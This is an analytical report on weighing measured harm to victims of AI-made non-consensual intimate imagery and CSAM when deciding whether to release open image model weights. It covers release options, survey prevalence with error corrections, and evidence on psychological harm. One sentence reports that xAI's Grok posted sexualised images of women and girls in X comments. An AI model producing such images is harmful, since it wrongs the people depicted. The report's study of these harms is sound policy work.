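# Weighing measured victim harm in decisions to release open image models

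## Open image models, image-based abuse and the choice of how to release

An image generator is a program that makes pictures from written descriptions and, in many current versions, edits photographs that users supply. Its developer can keep the model on its own servers and let the public send requests, or publish it for anyone to download. Some people use downloaded models to make sexual images of real people without their consent. Researchers have begun to count these victims and measure the harm to them, but a developer cannot decide what to do about a particular model from a count of victims alone. Publishing a model is also irreversible, because the developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

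### What a developer gives away with the weights

Developers make image generators by training them on captioned pictures. OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, a generator from 2022, on hundreds of millions of pictures from the internet, according to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. Many generators are diffusion models, which learn during training to remove random noise that software has added to pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it over many small steps, with the written description guiding each one. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the research behind the open model Stable Diffusion, moved this process from individual pixels to a compressed version of the picture, which takes far less computing. The finished model ran on consumer graphics cards and made a picture in a few seconds, according to Stability AI's *Stable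 Diffusion Launch Announcement*.

Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which anyone with a copy and a suitable computer can use to run the model. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them for download, so that anyone can run and modify it outside the developer's control.

With a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, which handle every request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes two systems that run checks on OpenAI's machines. One checks a request before it reaches the generator, and the other checks any uploaded photograph and then the finished picture before the user sees it. Someone who downloads a model either gets no such checks or gets copies they can remove.

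*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that set open weights apart. More people can use the model, they can customise it more deeply, and they can run and adapt it on their own machines. The developer can neither monitor what they do nor withdraw the weights later. These properties produce both the benefits and the risks. A firm with confidential pictures and a man who wants a fake nude of a colleague both gain from a model whose use nobody else can monitor. A developer that hosts its model can fix a fault for every user at once, but one that has released the weights can only offer a better version and hope that people stop using the old one.

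### The abuse and the terms for it

Image-based sexual abuse means taking, making or sharing real or fake intimate images of a person without consent, or threatening to do so. Synthetic NCII (non-consensual intimate imagery) is the part of this abuse in which someone uses software to make or alter an intimate image of a real, identifiable adult. Newspapers often write "deepfake pornography", but *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) notes that activists reject the phrase because "pornography" implies consent. Researchers also use different definitions. Ding and colleagues' own term covers making images, sharing them and threatening to share them to get money, while other writers use NCII for the making alone, so two studies of NCII can count different acts.

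AI-generated CSAM is child sexual abuse material that someone has made or altered with AI. The term covers material with no identifiable victim, including pictures of children who do not exist. ECPAT's *Terminology Guidelines* (2025), a reference work for child-protection agencies, explains why. Some of the harm falls on real children whose likeness an offender has used. But offenders also use synthetic material to groom children, and it helps sustain a market for abuse images and may make viewers more likely to approach a child. It also hinders police, who may mistake a photograph of a real child in danger for an AI-generated image.

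Adult and child material need separate handling, mainly because an adult can consent to an intimate image and a child cannot. The legality of an adult image therefore often depends on consent, which the image does not show. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court struck down a ban that covered images made without exploiting any real child, so Ding and Suresh (2025) slightly overstate the law when they write in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that US federal law forbids any sexually explicit depiction of a minor. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, concludes that the US Constitution still protects some AI-generated CSAM as speech, though not faked sexual images of real teenagers. Most of Europe is stricter. Britain makes it a crime to create, possess or share AI-generated CSAM, as the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act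 2026* (2026) confirms. By ECPAT's count, only three of the 48 states that have ratified the Lanzarote Convention, a European treaty against the sexual abuse of children, have opted out of criminalising material in which every child is imaginary.

The timing of the harm may also differ. In *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt say that CSAM does harm as soon as someone creates it, whereas other synthetic content does harm only when someone shares it. The claim about other content seems doubtful for adult victims. Ding and Suresh count non-consensual creation as abuse in its own right, and a woman who finds fake nudes of herself on a colleague's computer has been wronged even if he never showed them to anyone.

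This difference affects developers most when they test their models. A developer can ask a model for images of nude adults who do not exist and examine the results, but running the same test with children may be a crime. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote as a British Home Office minister that companies were "legally blocked" from testing a model's ability to produce CSAM or NCII, or ran a serious legal risk if they tried, and proposed a defence for authorised testers. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that the United States has no federal protection for people who run such tests. Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI* advises companies to test what the law allows and avoid the illegal content itself.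 Evidence about a model's capacity to make CSAM is therefore mostly indirect.

Training data, however, is easier to clear of CSAM than of non-consensual sexual images of adults. Developers can check their training images against law enforcement databases of confirmed CSAM. Ding and Suresh note that a similar database is much harder to build for adults, because an image doesn't show whether the person in it consented.

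### From developer to victim

A person can make synthetic NCII without handling a model's weights. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes the supply chain that makes this possible. A developer trains a model and uploads it to a distribution platform, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, which hosts models for download. Other people download the model, train it further on pictures they choose and upload the result, called a derivative model, often as a small add-on file known as a LoRA. Someone else may modify the derivative again. A business can then use one of these models to run a nudification tool, which is an app, site or bot that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The customer needs no technical skill, only a picture of a classmate or colleague, perhaps from a yearbook or a social media page. The fake can then be shared through the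 same channels as any other picture.

Kamachee and colleagues call developers and platforms the critical bottlenecks because few organisations train capable models and few large platforms distribute them, while the people further down the chain are numerous and hard to find. But platforms do not fully control distribution. When Civitai banned models of real people in 2025, users re-uploaded many of them to Hugging Face, according to reporting that Ding and colleagues cite. Ding and colleagues also identify 11 kinds of technology involved in the abuse, including the search engines, advertising platforms, app stores and payment processors that bring customers to nudification tools and collect the money. A developer deciding about one model has very little control over these technologies.

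Not all the abuse passes through the chain. Open-source face-swapping and undressing programs have circulated since 2017, years before general-purpose generators could produce convincing photographs, and Ding and Suresh describe the nudification services as built on them. Kamachee and colleagues mainly blame a small number of newer models whose developers trained them on web data containing pornography, published the weights and did too little to prevent misuse. Both accounts may be partly right. The operators of nudification tools do not disclose which models they run, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that connects the tools to the models inside them. Hosted models have also been used for abuse. In December 2025, users of X had Grok, xAI's chatbot, produce sexualised images of women and girls, which it posted directly in the comments. Releasing another open model could make a large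 difference if abusers move to whatever is newest and most realistic, but it would change little if they are content with old or hosted tools.

### Release options, and two releases of 2022

Developers have more options than publishing a model's weights or keeping them private. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access, drawn from five years of releases of text and image systems.

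| Level of access | What outsiders get | Early example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or a few chosen samples | Google's Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | OpenAI's GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months |
| Hosted | Use through the developer's own website or bot | Midjourney |
| Cloud or API | Use through a programming interface, sometimes with further training | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
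| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every component, including data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

The term open weights covers the last two rows. Staged release is a route through the other levels rather than a level itself, with a decision at each step. Developers lose the most control between the programming interface and the download. While a model stays on its developer's servers, the developer can watch for misuse, limit how many pictures a user makes and close accounts. A developer can attach a licence that forbids abuse to a downloadable model, but Solaiman observes that nobody can fully monitor what users do with it, which makes the licence hard to enforce. A company that hosts a model this year can still publish it next year, but a company that has published a model cannot undo the release. Solaiman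 does not conclude that closed release is best. It concentrates power in a few large firms and shuts out the researchers who might find a model's faults.

Two releases in 2022 still shape the argument. OpenAI previewed DALL·E 2 to a small group of trusted users in April. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) announced in May that up to 1,000 people a week would join them from a waiting list, and a wider beta followed in July. OpenAI did not release the weights. Before training, it had used classifiers to remove sexual and violent pictures from the data. It set them to let as little as possible through, reasoning that a model can always be taught more later but can hardly be made to forget. With open weights, anyone can do that further training. The filters removed roughly 5% of the dataset, most of it harmless. They also reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions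 by 14%, compared with 6% for "man", and OpenAI largely corrected this skew by reweighting the data. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* also describes filters on prompts and uploads, techniques to prevent photorealistic faces of real people, and automated and human monitoring. Researchers still got some explicit pictures out of the model, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it at scale to make synthetic NCII of particular people.

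Stability AI, a start-up, began with restricted access to Stable Diffusion and planned to widen it, but by Solaiman's account the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release. The official public release came on 22 August. The programmer Willison (2022) wrote in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* that the model differed from DALL·E because "they released the whole thing". Its training pictures came from LAION-5B, a huge collection from the web, and the developers favoured pictures that a model rated as beautiful. Later audits showed that LAION-5B held a substantial amount of pornography and also CSAM. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* made users responsible for legal and ethical use under the licence, and described a safety classifier, on by default, with settings that users could "readily" adjust. In practice anyone who downloaded the model could switch the classifier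 off, Kamachee and colleagues write, and Stability AI did not publicly report any testing for NCII. Derivatives of the 1.x models became effective tools for abuse, at first mostly of celebrities. Within months, volunteers had written software that made the models easier to use and to adapt to a particular person, and private individuals became targets too.

The pair makes a poor experiment on openness, with DALL·E 2 as the control, because the two companies differed in their training data, their filters and whether they released the weights. Neither release combined open weights with thoroughly filtered data. Comparing them therefore cannot establish how much of the later abuse was due to publication and how much to what the published model had learned.

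### The decision

A developer with a finished model has to decide whether to publish the weights, and if so when and on what conditions, given what researchers know about the people harmed with such tools. Kapoor and colleagues call for assessing the marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what would happen with existing tools. They name intimate images of specific people, made with customised models, as a case where open weights can bring new risk.

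An invented example helps to keep the reasoning concrete. Assume a country of 50 million adults, and a developer that has just finished Model M, a generator of photorealistic pictures that can also edit photographs. Assume that M runs on a good home computer, that nobody outside the company has a copy, and that other open-weight generators are already in circulation. The developer would then work through these steps:

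1. Count the adults whom someone has ever victimised with synthetic NCII, and the number newly victimised each year. Cases involving children need a separate count.
2. Measure how badly the abuse harms them, and for how long.
3. Find out which tools the abusers used, and what share of the abuse comes from models like M.
4. Estimate what M would add. Many people who would misuse M would otherwise have used another tool, and their victims do not count against the release unless M makes the abuse worse.
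5. Test M and its safeguards, both as the company would ship it and as outsiders could modify it.
6. Estimate the benefits of open weights over those of a hosted service, since hosting would deliver some of the same benefits.
7. Put harm and benefit on one scale as far as that is possible, and say where it is not.
8. Choose a level of access and the conditions that go with it, bearing in mind that no condition can bring the weights back.

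## Counting the people who are victimised

The developer of Model M must first estimate how many people are victimised. Prevalence is the share of adults who have ever been victimised with synthetic NCII, and incidence is the share newly victimised in a given period, such as a year. A release decision depends mainly on incidence, because a new model can only affect abuse that happens after its release. Researchers have mostly measured prevalence, because asking people whether they have ever been victimised is easier than following them from year to year. Published rates run from 0.7% of adults in Belgium to 36.3% of teenagers in the United States. Much of that spread comes from how researchers recruited their respondents and what they asked.

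### Surveys of adults

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 16,693 adults in ten countries, which the polling firm YouGov ran in May and June 2023. YouGov recruited at least 1,600 people per country from its online panels, and the researchers weighted the answers to match each population by age, gender and region. Of the respondents, 2.2% reported having been victims of "deepfake pornography" since turning 18 (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 2.6%). Respondents said that someone had made such a video of them (1.2%), posted or sent one (1.3%), or threatened to (1.2%). These shares add up to more than 2.2% because some people reported more than one of the acts.

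The 2.2% figure covers only part of synthetic NCII. The researchers first asked about image-based sexual abuse in general, then asked anyone who reported a digitally altered image whether it was a video and, if so, whether the video was a deepfake. They counted only people who answered yes to both questions. This excluded anyone depicted only in a still image, such as one made with a nudification tool, and anyone who was unsure how a video of them had been faked.

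The victimisation rate was below 1% in Belgium and Poland, 2.3% in the United States, 3.1% in South Korea and 3.7% in Australia. Umbach and colleagues weighted each country by population in the combined result, so the United States and Mexico count for far more than Belgium or Denmark. The unweighted average of the ten countries is about 1.9%.

More men than women reported that someone had made a deepfake of them (1.6% against 0.7%). The gap for sharing was small enough to be chance. By contrast, *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* (Lazard, Capdevila and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of the videos in which 98% of deepfakes were pornographic and 99% of those targeted women. Umbach and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Blackmailers often target men and may never post the fake, and many of the women in the online videos are actresses and musicians, who rarely turn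 up in a survey panel. A count of videos also includes a famous woman once for every video of her, whereas a survey can include her only once.

Some of the same researchers later surveyed 7,231 adults in Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States about committing this abuse and viewing the results. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* that 3.2% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share sexual deepfakes. The rate was 6.1% in Britain, 3.5% in Australia and 2.6% in the United States. These rates do not measure the share of people victimised, because one person can target many others and several people can pass on the same fake. In the 2023 survey, the rate was 2.4% in Australia and the same 2.6% in the United States, even though the later questions covered photographs as well as videos. The researchers used different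 panel companies for the two surveys, so the figures are weak evidence of a trend in either country.

### Surveys of children and teenagers

Researchers have surveyed teenagers more often than adults. In the autumn of 2024, Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, asked 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in an online survey whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had "ever used technology to create deepfake nudes" of them. *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) reports that 6%, or 82 people, said yes. The rate was highest, at 10%, among boys aged 13 and 14 and women aged 18 to 20, but these groups are small. The survey included 146 boys aged 13 and 14, so 10% is about 15 people, and sampling error alone would allow a true rate from about 5% to 15%.

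UNICEF, ECPAT and the police organisation INTERPOL surveyed households in 11 countries, questioning one child aged 12 to 17 and one parent or caregiver in each household. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) reports that at least 1.2 million children had their images "manipulated into sexually explicit deepfakes" in the past year. This total is an estimate scaled up from the samples, although UNICEF writes that the children "disclosed" the abuse. In the worst-affected countries, the rate was 1 in 25 children.

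The American charity Common Sense Media surveyed 1,314 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in November and December 2025 for *Teens in the AI Era* (2026). Of these, 44% said they had seen sexual content they believed was AI-generated. The researchers asked only those 586 teenagers who was depicted, and 24% said they had seen themselves or someone they knew. The press release (Common Sense Media, 2026) wrongly applied this figure to all teens, stating that almost a quarter had seen AI sexual material "depicting themselves or someone they know". The correct share of all teens is about 11% (24% of 44%).

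Even the 11% includes teenagers who had only seen a fake of somebody else, so it is not a rate of victimisation. Among the 586, 11% (the match is a coincidence) had seen AI sexual content of themselves, which is about 5% of all the teenagers surveyed. The 5% may include some who made the pictures themselves, since Common Sense Media found that some teenagers do. It leaves out anyone who had heard about a fake of themselves but never saw it.

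Steel (2026), in *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*, reports a rate several times higher. Steel surveyed 557 Americans aged 13 to 17 in January 2025. Of these, 36.3% said someone had made a naked AI image of them without their consent, and 33.2% said someone had shared one.

| Survey | Respondents | What counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
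| Umbach and colleagues | 16,693 adults, ten countries, 2023 | A deepfake sexual video that someone made, shared or threatened to share | Since age 18 | 2.2% |
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13–20, United States, 2024 | A deepfake nude that someone made | Ever | 6% |
| Steel | 557 people aged 13–17, United States, 2025 | A naked AI image that someone made without consent | Ever | 36.3% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314 people aged 13–17, United States, 2025 | Having seen AI sexual content of oneself | Ever | About 5% |
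| UNICEF | Children aged 12–17, 11 countries | Images manipulated into sexual deepfakes | Past year | Up to 4% in some countries |

### Why the results differ

The gap between Thorn and Steel is the hardest to explain. Both asked American teenagers, little more than three months apart, whether someone had made fake nudes of them. Thorn found that 6% said yes, and Steel found 36.3%. The abuse cannot have increased sixfold in that time. Steel's other results are also unusual. 55.3% of its respondents said they had made an image with a nudification tool, whereas Common Sense Media found ten months later that only 8% of teenagers had ever made AI sexual content of any kind.

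Part of the reason may be who took part. Steel used a commercial panel and had to show parents the questions first. Of 9,098 parents who saw the form, 967 agreed. Families who accept such a survey may differ greatly from those who refuse, but the direction of the difference is unclear. Steel suggests that parents may have refused for religious or cultural reasons, but parents whose child has already been a victim may also be keener than most to take part. The 202 teenagers who reported a non-consensual image are 36.3% of those who finished the survey, but would be only 2.2% of the 9,098 families. The true rate is unlikely to be that low, since none of the other children could have been victims, but the gap between the two figures shows how much the estimate depends on the nine in ten families whose parents did not agree.

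There is also some doubt about who answered the survey. Of the 936 young people who took it, 264 gave an age outside 13 to 17, although their parents had just agreed to a survey of that age group. Steel removed those 264, but if over a quarter of the respondents were the wrong people or gave the wrong age, some of those who remained may have been unreliable too.

Household surveys such as UNICEF's avoid part of this problem because the researchers choose the households instead of relying on people who have signed up to answer questions for rewards. But their results are less reliable if a child is reluctant to talk about sexual images with family nearby. Thorn, Common Sense Media and Umbach and colleagues all recruited online and used quotas, weights or both. Weighting can give a sample the right number of 15-year-old girls from the South, but it cannot ensure that those girls have had typical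 experiences. Likewise, Common Sense Media's margin of error of 2.7 percentage points accounts only for chance variation in who was sampled, not for how people who join panels differ from everyone else.

Researchers also count different acts. Umbach and colleagues counted threats and sharing, but only for videos, while Thorn counted any nude image but asked only whether someone had made it. Lazard and colleagues reviewed 64 articles and found that researchers often group deepfakes with other kinds of abuse or with ordinary photo editing, which makes it hard to report how common deepfakes are. These choices affect the totals. In the three-country survey of perpetrators that Hedrih describes, a further 1.4% of respondents had made, shared or threatened to share altered sexual images without using AI, and 0.5% were unsure whether AI was involved. All of these images count as synthetic NCII,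 but the developer needs to know how many involved AI, because a new generator is unlikely to affect the rest.

Some surveys count victims and their friends together. An Australian study from early 2026 covered 1,894 people aged 16 to 18. Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), a page from an Australian member of parliament, reports the study's finding that at least one in 25 had experienced online sexual victimisation involving AI before turning 18, or had a close friend who had. It adds that this equates to at least one young person in every Year 12 classroom. A reader could easily assume that this person is a victim, but he or she may only be a victim's close friend. Suppose each respondent has five close friends and victims are spread evenly among the groups. A combined rate of 4% would then mean that only about 0.7% of young people were victims themselves. (Victims probably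 cluster in the same schools and groups of friends, so the true rate is probably higher.) The same effect appears in Thorn's data, where 13% of respondents knew someone who had been targeted with deepfake nudes, about twice the share who had been targeted themselves.

Counting witnesses is an even less direct way to count victims, because a whole class can see someone make one picture. In a British survey, 12% of teenagers had seen people their age use AI to make sexual pictures or videos of others, according to Nation.Cymru's *60% of children worried about AI being used to make inappropriate images*.

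The period a survey question covers also matters. The share of people who have ever been victimised can only rise as they get older, while the share victimised in the past year can fall. Neither is quite the same as incidence, the share who are new victims. UNICEF's figure for the past year includes children who had also been victimised before then, so it may exceed incidence. Umbach and colleagues collected their answers only about nine months after Stable Diffusion's public release, so their results include little of any victimisation that later models have added. None of the five surveys in the table repeats an earlier one with the same question and the same kind of sample, so they cannot show how fast victimisation is growing.

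### Mistaken answers

Some survey respondents who have never been victims will say that they have, perhaps because they rush to collect the reward, misread the question or answer as a joke. These false answers can double the estimate for a rare experience, because non-victims greatly outnumber victims and even a small error rate among them produces many false reports. They have little effect on estimates for common experiences.

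The correction is the one that epidemiologists use for an imperfect medical test. Let *q* be the share of respondents who say yes, *p* the true share of victims and *f* the share of non-victims who say yes by mistake. If every victim answers correctly, then

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

and therefore

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (1 − *f*).

If 1% of non-victims say yes by mistake, the 2.2% from Umbach and colleagues corresponds to a true rate of (0.022 − 0.01) / 0.99, or about 1.2%. Out of 10,000 respondents, 220 say yes, and about 121 of them are victims. The other 99 are the 1% of the 9,879 non-victims who answered by mistake, and they make up nearly half of the apparent victims.

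The result is very sensitive to the assumed error:

| Non-victims who say yes by mistake (assumed) | True rate if 2.2% say yes |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.2% |
| 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1.2% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

No one has measured this error for questions about deepfakes, but the survey's Belgian results suggest a limit. Only 0.7% of respondents there said yes, and that figure includes any who did so by mistake, so the error among Belgians was probably no higher than 0.7%, or 1.2% at the top of the confidence interval. If respondents elsewhere were as careful, the corrected rate for all ten countries would be at least 1.5%. The staged questions may have reduced the error, because a careless respondent had to give several matching answers in a row to be counted as a victim. YouGov also screened out bots and people who answered too fast. An error of 1% is therefore possible but may be somewhat high. The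 published interval of 1.8% to 2.6% covers only sampling error, not mistaken answers.

The same assumed error would lower Thorn's 6% only to about 5%. However, teenagers may answer less carefully than adults. Among the boys aged 13 and 14 in Thorn's survey, 11% said they had used Hinge and 9% Grindr, both dating apps for adults. Thorn found similar rates of dating app use in earlier research, and some boys that young do lie about their age to get onto such apps. But boys who tick boxes for fun would produce the same numbers, and would also inflate the 10% of this group who reported being victims.

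It would take much more error to explain Steel's 36.3%. If the true figure were Thorn's 6%, about a third of the non-victims would have to have answered wrongly. The answer scale makes this slightly more plausible. Respondents chose between "I have never done this" and four degrees of having done it, from once or twice to regularly, so a teenager who clicked at random had a four in five chance of choosing something other than never. The wording also fits poorly with a question about what somebody else did. But Steel discarded people who rushed or gave the same answer to every question, and it is hard to believe that a third of the remainder were wrong. Error and selection together seem a likelier explanation than either alone.

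Steel calls the victimisation results a lower bound because the questions did not cover abuse by adults. The results would be a lower bound only if the 557 teenagers were typical and answered accurately. A developer who needs a rate for American teenagers would do better to use the 5% or 6% from the two larger surveys, which agree fairly well although their questions differed.

### Victims who never find out

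Other errors make the survey estimates too low. People can report only the abuse they know about, and synthetic NCII is easier to hide than most image-based abuse because the perpetrator needs a photograph of the victim but no contact with them. Umbach and colleagues note that people who make fakes for their own gratification, or to practise their technical skills, have little reason to tell the person in them. Others share the fakes in closed groups on Discord or Reddit. A Danish woman who answered the survey wrote that it was hard not to wonder whether she was already a victim "without knowing it".

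The correction can take account of this. Let *s* be the share of victims who know about the abuse and report it in the survey. The formula becomes

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If half of all victims know they were victimised and 1% of non-victims wrongly say they were, the raw figure of 2.2% implies a true rate of 0.012 / 0.49, or about 2.4%. The two errors happen to nearly cancel out. If half of victims know and no non-victims answer wrongly, the true rate is 4.4%.

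Nobody knows the value of *s*, and researchers cannot find it by asking victims. Perpetrators could in principle supply it, because they know whom they have targeted. In the 2023 survey, 1.0% of adults admitted to making deepfake pornography and 1.2% said that someone had made it of them. If each maker had targeted three different adults in the same countries, 3% of adults would be victims, and more than half of them would not know it. The number of targets could be much larger. Common Sense Media reports that boys at a New Jersey high school made fake nudes of more than 30 girls in 2023. The number could also be smaller, because many makers choose celebrities whom thousands of other people have already targeted, and some who admit to making fakes may be joking. To estimate *s*, researchers would have to ask perpetrators how many private individuals they had targeted and how many of those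 had found out.

Greater awareness can also raise the rate that surveys find, even if abuse has not increased. Victims may become more likely to discover fakes of themselves because schools warn about them or search tools improve. In 2023, only 28.1% of the respondents in the ten countries knew even a little about deepfake pornography, and that share has probably grown since.

### Reports and images are not victims

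Hotlines and clearing houses publish totals that rise much faster than any survey result. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit, finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to have it removed. Its analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, 14% more than in 2024 (*‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*). The IWF's count of AI-generated videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025 (IWF, 2026).

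These totals could rise or fall without any change in the number of children harmed. One offender can make hundreds of pictures of the same child, or of a child who does not exist. If the 8,029 includes the videos, as it appears to, still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000 to 4,600, while videos rose from almost nothing. Adding the two hides both changes, and a developer cannot learn from either count how many real children were in the material.

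Analysts also have to decide which images are AI-generated. Euronews' *‘Infinite violations’* (2026) reports that the IWF labels an image as AI-generated based on signs such as obvious mistakes in the picture or a claim by the victim. As models improve, they make fewer obvious mistakes, so the most realistic fakes are the most likely to be counted as photographs. The IWF's count could therefore be too low for the kind of model a developer is considering releasing.

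The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the American clearing house for suspected child sexual abuse material, and most of its reports come from technology companies. One report may contain a single file or thousands. Several companies can report copies of the same picture, and a company that starts scanning its service more thoroughly will send more reports even if its users' behaviour hasn't changed. A jump in NCMEC's total can therefore mean more abuse, more copying or better detection.

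Reports from victims come closer to a count of people. In Britain, children can use a service called Report Remove to report sexual images of themselves. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* gives a figure of 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about images that the child believed to be fake, compared with 397 in the whole of 2025. Not all of these images involved AI, and a child can report more than once. A more serious problem is that the figure misses children who never report. Of the 82 victims in Thorn's survey, only 35% had reported the perpetrator to an app or platform and only 21% had gone to the police. If British children behave similarly, most victims are missing from the total, and the total could double simply because more victims had heard of the service.

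Even so, a sudden change in such figures can show where to look, as the move from still images to video does. But the figures all concern children, so they leave out the number of adult victims, which the developer of Model M needs first.

### A yearly figure for Model M's country

The developer has to convert a 2023 prevalence into a yearly incidence. Deepfake tools reached the public in late 2017, about five and a half years before Umbach and colleagues carried out their survey. Spread evenly over that time, the raw 2.2% comes to 0.4% of adults a year, and the corrected 1.2% to about 0.2%. The rate in 2023 was probably above average, because the tools became easier to use over the period. The survey also left out still pictures, and the tools have improved again since. The 0.4% figure therefore seems the more sensible starting point, although it makes no allowance for mistaken answers.

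This example assumes that 0.4% of adults in Model M's country become victims of synthetic NCII each year. With 50 million adults, that is 200,000 people. This figure excludes children and covers only adults who know about the abuse, because the underlying surveys could not count victims who were unaware of it. Each tenth of a percentage point adds or removes 50,000 people, so the developer should repeat the later steps with 0.2% (100,000 people) and 0.8% (400,000 people) to see whether the decision changes.

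## Measuring the psychological harm

The 200,000 adults assumed to become victims each year in Model M's country would suffer to different degrees. Some would shrug off a crude fake that nobody else had seen, while others would fall into depression or leave a job. Researchers have little data on victims of synthetic images, and much of it comes from interviews. They have far more on image-based sexual abuse as a whole, which mostly involves real images. A developer has to use both kinds of evidence and judge how far findings about real photographs apply to fakes.

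### What victims of synthetic images describe

*There is nothing fake about the harm* (Flynn, Eaton and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 Australian adults in June 2024. Fifteen had been victims of sexual deepfakes and ten had been perpetrators. The researchers recruited them from a survey panel, interviewed each by video call for an average of 48 minutes, and searched the transcripts for recurring themes.

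Much of what the victims described also follows abuse with real images. They spoke of anxiety, depression, shame, heavy drinking and lost trust. Some of the harm affected their work. Someone posted fakes of one woman, Taylor (all names are pseudonyms), on an invented page on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. One of her managers followed the page, and when she told him it was fake, he said he had thought it was a "side hustle". Another woman feared that an employer's background check would find a fake of her. Kim, who works with children in a small community, worried that someone would report her at work. She also received threats against herself and her mother.

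Flynn and colleagues describe having to disprove the images as a burden specific to fakes. One woman, Stella, dreaded having to convince a male police officer that the pictures did not show her. The man who sent her the fakes insisted that they were of her and said nobody else would be able to tell. Even convincing people may help a victim little, because in experiments that Flynn and colleagues cite, some viewers kept relying on a deepfake after learning that it was one.

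Fakes may be easier to bear in other respects. The victim can truthfully say that she never posed for the picture, which may help if people believe her, and she need not regret having trusted someone with it. Flynn and colleagues compared their interviews with earlier research on real images, not with a second group of interviews, so they cannot establish whether fakes do more harm overall. They also list ease of production and scale among the distinctive features of deepfake abuse, but these mainly affect the number of victims. A developer who included them in both the number of victims and the harm per victim would count them twice.

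Fifteen interviews are enough to find the common kinds of harm but not to measure how common they are. If researchers interviewed 15 victims chosen at random, they would have a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of including at least one with a harm that affects one victim in ten. For a harm that affects one in a hundred, the chance would be 14%. If eight of the 15 described some harm, the true share among all victims could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%.

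These 15 people were not a random sample either. They volunteered, and the researchers point out that the worst-affected victims may not have. The researchers quote only female victims, although four of the 15 were men. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025) appears to draw on the same interviews rather than add a second group of victims. One perpetrator in it describes altering real sexual pictures of a woman to make them look worse, so some cases are part real and part fake.

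### How many victims report serious harm

The ten-country survey of 2023, the source of the 2.2% victimisation rate, also covered other kinds of image-based sexual abuse. In *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) analysed the answers of 3,189 people who had experienced at least one kind, such as being secretly filmed or having someone steal, share, threaten to share or fake an intimate picture of them. Asked about their most significant experience, 61.4% named at least one harm from a list, and 33.4% said the abuse had damaged their mental health. They most often reported feeling annoyed and angry.

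The list had no option for "none", so people who had come to no harm could only tick "other", decline to answer, or choose something that did not quite fit. Umbach and colleagues read 274 of the explanations people gave for ticking "other", and 74% said that the abuse had had no effect. One Dutch woman wrote that she did not see a problem because the man had kept the footage to himself. Asking about the most significant experience also raises the figures, because people with several experiences left out the milder ones. An earlier survey in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, which Umbach and colleagues summarise, found a similar split. Of its 957 victims, 61.1% reported negative feelings and 38.9% reported neutral or positive ones, such as finding it funny.

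Men and women were equally likely to have been victims of some kind of abuse, but women were 1.69 times as likely to report damage to their mental health. Assuming equal numbers of male and female victims, roughly 42% of the women and 25% of the men reported such damage. *Nonconsensual Pornography Among U.S. Adults* (Ruvalcaba and Eaton, 2019) found that women whose images someone had shared had worse psychological wellbeing than other women, whereas male victims did not differ from other men. This gender difference matters for Model M because 9.4% of men but only 6.6% of women in the ten-country survey said that someone had digitally altered or created a sexual image of them. Applying the same harm rates to this mix of victims would lower the share with mental-health damage from 33% to about 32%. The correction would be larger for a harm that fell almost entirely on women.

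The largest figures on lasting harm concern abuse in childhood. *Life impact following childhood Image-Based Sexual Abuse victimization* (Colburn et al., 2025) surveyed 6,204 Americans aged 18 to 28. The 2,833 who had been victims described 4,205 incidents. In 29% of the incidents, the victim reported a "significant or devastating" impact on their life as an adult. Lasting impact was more likely when the victim was younger at the first abuse, when the abuse went on for longer, and when someone had taken or shared images without consent.

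The 29% represents about 1,220 incidents, and many victims described more than one incident. At most 43% of victims suffered a severe incident, and the share would be that high only if each one happened to a different person. The sample deliberately included extra members of sexual and gender minorities, so neither percentage describes young Americans in general.

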